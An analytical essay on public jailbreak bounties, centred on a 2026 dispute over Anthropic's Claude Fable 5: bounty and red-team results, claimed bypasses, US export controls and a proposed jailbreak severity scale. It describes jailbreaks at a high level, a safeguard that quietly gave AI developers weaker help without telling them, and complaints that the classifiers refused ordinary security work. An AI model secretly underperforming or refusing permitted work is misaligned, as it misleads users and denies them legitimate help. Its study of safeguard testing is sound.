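Uneven coverage could undermine the signal even if people respond to it rationally. In the earlier invented example, a company with a weak safeguard expected to lose $2 million by inviting attackers, because a break would cost it $4 million in trust. Suppose only one in eight of the people who matter to the company hear about a break, so that this cost falls to $500,000. With the same 60% chance of a break and $1 million gain from surviving, the company then expects:

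0.4 × $1 million − 0.6 × $0.5 million = $0.1 million

If the press covers a company's invitation to attackers much more widely than the outcome, a company with a weak safeguard can gain by issuing one. The invitation then doesn't distinguish it from a company with a strong safeguard. How widely the press covers the outcome therefore matters as much as whether the company publishes it.

### The arguments for and against wide publicity

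The main argument for publicity is that it brings in people the company would not have thought to invite. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne argues that outside researchers find flaws others miss and provide continuous real-world testing. HackerOne sells access to such researchers, but his argument has some support. The demo attracted 339 people who passed at least one level, while the private bounty had 183 active participants.

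Publicity also makes a company answerable for its claims. Anthropic promised at launch to announce any successes in an update to the same post, so people would have noticed if it had published nothing after 10 February. Kai Shu, a computer scientist at Emory University, told Communications of the ACM that organisations need to share techniques and benchmarks with researchers for the industry to make progress. Unlike many private bounties, a public test with published results shares some of this information.

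Critics first objected that the work was unpaid. TechRadar quoted a user on X who complained that Anthropic was having "the community do your work for you with no reward" to make more profit. Anthropic added prizes two days after the launch. It gave no reason in its change log, so it's unclear whether the complaints influenced the decision.

Headlines can also mislead customers. Aman Priyanshu, a researcher at Cisco, told Communications of the ACM that the biggest risk is organisations assuming their defences are 100% effective. Schneier made a similar complaint in 1998 about companies that treated an unclaimed prize as proof of security. Companies also face pressure to declare success early, because they want good news on launch day, when most reporters are paying attention. Anthropic mostly avoided this by reporting the universal jailbreak in the first paragraph of its results, though it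 then stressed that the system had resisted attacks for five of the seven days.

Copycats are a more practical concern. Willison put the demo's first question, about safety precautions for a chemical weapon, to DeepSeek's R1 model, which answered it. His purpose was harmless, but anyone could have done the same with the other questions. Lists of successful methods carry a similar risk, even if they give only general descriptions, as Anthropic's and HackerOne's did.

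The risks of a public launch are easiest to justify when the company needs many different attackers and can keep the dangerous details out of the test. They are harder to justify for biological weapons, where a few invited experts may find more while revealing less. For its next round in May 2025, Anthropic returned to a private bounty and started with researchers from its earlier programme. A company that chooses a public launch should send the results to every outlet that received the original announcement, with the number of successes in the headline.

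## The Claude Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it cited an outside bounty as part of its evidence that the model was safe. Three days later, after learning of a reported way to bypass the model's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls and Anthropic took the model offline. The controls lasted 18 days. Whether anyone had broken the safeguards depended largely on the definition used.

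### 9 June: the launch and the bounty claim

Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguard sufficient for such a model. In its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it had made Fable "safe for general use".

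The cybersecurity safeguard combines a probe and a classifier in two stages, as in Anthropic's latest Constitutional Classifiers. When the safeguard blocks a request, most Anthropic products send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A jailbreak of Fable is therefore useful to an attacker only if Fable gives more help than Opus 4.8 would.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests, describes the bounty, which Gray Swan ran with Anthropic. By 5 June participants had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believed took on the order of 1,000 hours, without finding a universal jailbreak. But they were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5, which was tested in a smaller private bounty.

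| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some multi-step attacks |
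| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five more seeking a universal one | Exploited a Firefox flaw; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

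Anthropic listed several reasons for caution about the bounties. Participants couldn't run highly automated attacks or go back a step after a block, as a real attacker might. The private bounty was short, and its identity checks limited the number of attempts. The probe on Opus 4.8 also differed from the one on Fable. Even without these problems, the results would be consistent, by the rule of three, with about one universal jailbreak every 330 hours.

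The UK AI Security Institute made the most progress against the launch version. Within a few hours, its testers got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably complete a long one. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model. It called its results interim and warned against using these times to compare Fable's safeguards with other models'.

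These results make the private bounty's 2,000 failures less reassuring. The safeguard had weaknesses that a skilled team could find quickly, and the bounty participants either missed them or couldn't use them to succeed under the rules. The two tests used different criteria, though. Bounty participants had to get the model to complete a task, while the institute also reported answers to single questions.

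Anthropic had predicted that the classifiers would hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but it didn't define "hold up". The prediction was wrong within hours if an answer to one harmful question counts as a failure, but the institute's interim results don't contradict it if only a universal jailbreak counts.

CyberScoop pointed out on launch day that Anthropic's announcement said there were no known universal jailbreaks but didn't say whether testers had found partial ones. The system card, published the same day, disclosed that they had, and SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reported the partial successes in detail.

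### The first claimed bypasses

Shortly after the launch, Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker who had also tried Anthropic's 2025 demo, claimed to have "liberated" Fable. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. He also published what he said were the model's internal instructions.

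Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, a long-standing weakness of language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms. It also said that Fable's answers contained only general information that was already public, and that some of the other answers Pliny posted didn't come from Fable. Those may have come from Opus 4.8, which takes over when the classifiers block a request.

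Pliny published the material, and Anthropic disputed its significance. SecurityWeek reported no independent check of either account. Anthropic used the word "jailbreak" more narrowly than usual, reserving it for attacks that bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. The word ordinarily includes getting a model to answer a request that its training makes it refuse, even if the answer is harmless.

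0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* claims that eleven techniques from the company's existing catalogue worked on Fable within hours of its release. 0DIN's business is collecting jailbreaks, so it benefits when they seem common. Before the launch, an unnamed Anthropic partner tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported that Fable complied with none of its harmful cybersecurity requests. Both reports could be true if 0DIN's techniques worked on other subjects or got past only the model's own refusals.

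Critics had more immediate success with a different safeguard. Anthropic had disclosed in the system card that Fable would give less effective help to people building advanced AI models, without telling them. After an outcry, Anthropic gave Wired a statement, quoted by Willison, in which it apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. By 11 June the company had changed the system card to say that such requests would go to an Opus model. Critics were able to bring this about without breaking the safeguard because Anthropic had described it in a public document.

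### 12 June: the export controls

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export either model or give access to any foreign person, "wherever located", according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

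Anthropic says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reporting that a US company had raised the matter with senior officials. Amazon's cloud service sells access to Fable, so the company was not a hostile outsider.

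The letter gave two legal grounds. One was a power to set interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain a product. Neither requires a universal jailbreak, so officials could object to a narrow one if they believed it gave a foreign intelligence service useful access.

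It is unclear whether the government had the power to do this. Mayer Brown considers it new for the department to treat access to an AI model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. The firm also found no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule to require licences worldwide. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

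Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by NewsTimes, that a Commerce spokesperson declined to comment on the letter. The licence requirement and its legal grounds are well documented, but there is much less documentation of the government's assessment of the jailbreak. Most of the technical account comes from Anthropic.

### From 26 June to 1 July: the way back

On 26 June, Lutnick issued a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not mention Fable. For a few days, therefore, approved organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody could use the version designed for the public. This suggests that officials trusted user vetting more than the classifiers, although they may simply have dealt first with organisations that defend critical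 infrastructure.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable would return the next day with a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that do get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

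The company also said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable by then, but the public had been able to use the model for only about three days.

### Does a narrow bypass count as a broken safeguard?

Anthropic mainly argues that the Amazon technique gave an attacker nothing new. It tested less capable models and found that many, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

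The second part of Anthropic's case concerns the classifiers' purpose. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a *safety margin*. It also distinguishes two kinds of non-universal jailbreak. A *minor* jailbreak gets an answer the classifiers would normally block but that is very unlikely to do harm. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help.

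Anthropic classified all the jailbreaks of Fable reported by then as minor. It had told SecurityWeek earlier in the month that Pliny's examples did not demonstrate a jailbreak, so the new terms allowed for attacks that worked but did little damage.

This is a good argument about harm, because blocking an exploit in Fable protects nobody if a criminal can get the same one from a small, widely available model. It is a weaker defense of the safeguard, which failed to block something Anthropic had set it to block. The same technique might also work on a harder problem that only Fable can solve. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it compared models only on the vulnerabilities in the report, and an attacker would choose others.

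The comparison also depends on how much help Anthropic gave the weaker models, which the post doesn't specify. Finding a flaw in a large program is much harder than recognising it after someone has pointed to the right file.

In a July post on what Fable should block, Anthropic classed finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk work, much of which it expects to allow. It classed developing exploits as high-risk work, which it intends to block for now. The Amazon researchers obtained both kinds of output. Their exploit was a simple demonstration and may be far from usable in a real attack, but under Anthropic's categories it looks closer to high-risk work than to the "routine defensive cybersecurity work" that Anthropic described.

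The government's testers seem to have agreed with Anthropic that the safeguards were strong overall. Anthropic reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the same department that had imposed the controls, tested both the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* wrote that CAISI's researchers had "described them" that way, but attributed the account to Anthropic. The phrase is therefore Anthropic's report of the testers' conclusion, and it comes without their methods or results. Even a very strong safeguard can also let a narrow attack through.

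Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, presented it as settled that someone had got past Fable's restrictions within days. This fits his view, in a 1998 essay, that a partial weakness is a finding. One of his readers replied that Pliny's attack meant "not much" because it took experience and tools that hardly any users have. The reader has a point about ordinary users, but the government's legal case was about intelligence services, and a well-funded one could hire such experts.

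### Critics who thought the safeguards too strict

Many security professionals complained that the classifiers blocked too much. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, said Fable rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security researcher, said asking Fable to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. SC Media reported both complaints at launch, before the new classifier made Fable stricter.

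In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi estimated that the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and AI development interrupted about 5% of an ordinary user's requests. He called them overeager but understood why Anthropic cared more about missed attacks than about false alarms. He thought the public's realistic alternative was to use the weaker Opus for everything, so Fable was still the better option even if it was unavailable 5% of the time.

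The export controls made this trade-off worse for users. Anthropic trained a classifier to stop a single narrow bypass that it considered nearly harmless, but the classifier also flags more innocent requests during everyday coding and debugging, which led to more refusals. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* pointed out that users had already found the first release too restrictive.

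Anthropic later relaxed the rule for a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. In its July report on the model, Anthropic said the safeguards were the same as Fable's, except that they allow work on vulnerabilities in source code. It had found Opus 5 substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting vulnerabilities. The change is consistent with Anthropic's argument that the same request is more dangerous when a more capable model answers it.

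### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks, which left governments without a standard for when to act. In its July post, it proposed a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale and invited comments by email. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

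Assessors first score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have | No gain | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets or tasks |
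| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeping it secret | Already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak. This rule stops a company from calculating an embarrassing level and then arguing it down, but the four scores still depend on the judgment of whoever chooses them.

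Capability gain matters more than the other axes because a score of zero on it ends the calculation and makes the jailbreak CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of its examples, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, and the jailbreaks count as severe. In the third, a present-day model finds the same flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

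If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, that jailbreak would probably also be rated CJS-0, even if it were easy to use and already public. The scale is therefore not a neutral way to settle the June dispute, because it incorporates Anthropic's argument that a bypass hardly matters if weaker models can do the same.

Measuring a jailbreak's severity against other tools makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond. But if one developer releases a capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models will be rated less severe, even though their safeguards are no better. A developer could avoid this by publishing both the severity of each jailbreak and whether the safeguard was supposed to stop it.

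Secrecy also lowers the rating. A technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and its score rises once it becomes public. This is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, but a company that requires bounty participants to stay silent would also make its own flaws look less severe.

The scale doesn't settle who should do the scoring. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* draws on Gleave's experience leading FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers. He and his co-author report that AI companies listen to findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. In the bounties for the most dangerous subjects, companies grade researchers' work against criteria the researchers can't see. A public scale would help with the hidden criteria, but the company would still decide the final score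 unless someone independent could review it.

### The new reporting programme and later developments

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable. Its existing public bounty there had excluded jailbreaks. Unlike the Gray Swan bounty, which set fixed tasks, the new programme lets researchers report anything they think gets past the cyber safeguards. In its announcements, Anthropic promised to review the reports but didn't mention a reward. The company said it would also set up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock and start deploying defences immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

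In a September document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still linked to its July proposal for the severity scale. The link shows the company hadn't abandoned the idea, but it doesn't show that other developers had adopted it.

The same month, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described a possible setback for outside testing. If the report is accurate, the UK AI Security Institute lost early access to the newer model only months after it got further against Fable's safeguards than the bounty participants had. The report alone doesn't show that Anthropic withheld access because of those findings.

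### What the bounty did for Anthropic's credibility

Anthropic published its bounty results three days before the government imposed the controls. Officials may have found the results unconvincing or may not have considered them. The bounty was also mainly for universal jailbreaks, so its results did not directly address the narrow one described in the Amazon report.

The tests may still have helped Anthropic get the controls lifted. A company with no record of outside testing might have found it harder to persuade the government that one bypass was an exception. But Anthropic also added a classifier, gave officials more evidence and promised them earlier access to future models, so nobody can tell how much the bounty contributed. Finding out would require several similar disputes involving companies with and without bounties.

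The dispute shows that a company can suffer a large loss from a jailbreak that nobody in its bounty found. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable for more than two weeks over a finding the company considered minor. This could make other developers nervous about inviting attacks, but Anthropic would have faced the same risk without a bounty, because anyone with access to a public model can look for jailbreaks and take the results to the government or the press. A developer that invites attacks before release at least has a chance to hear about a weakness first.
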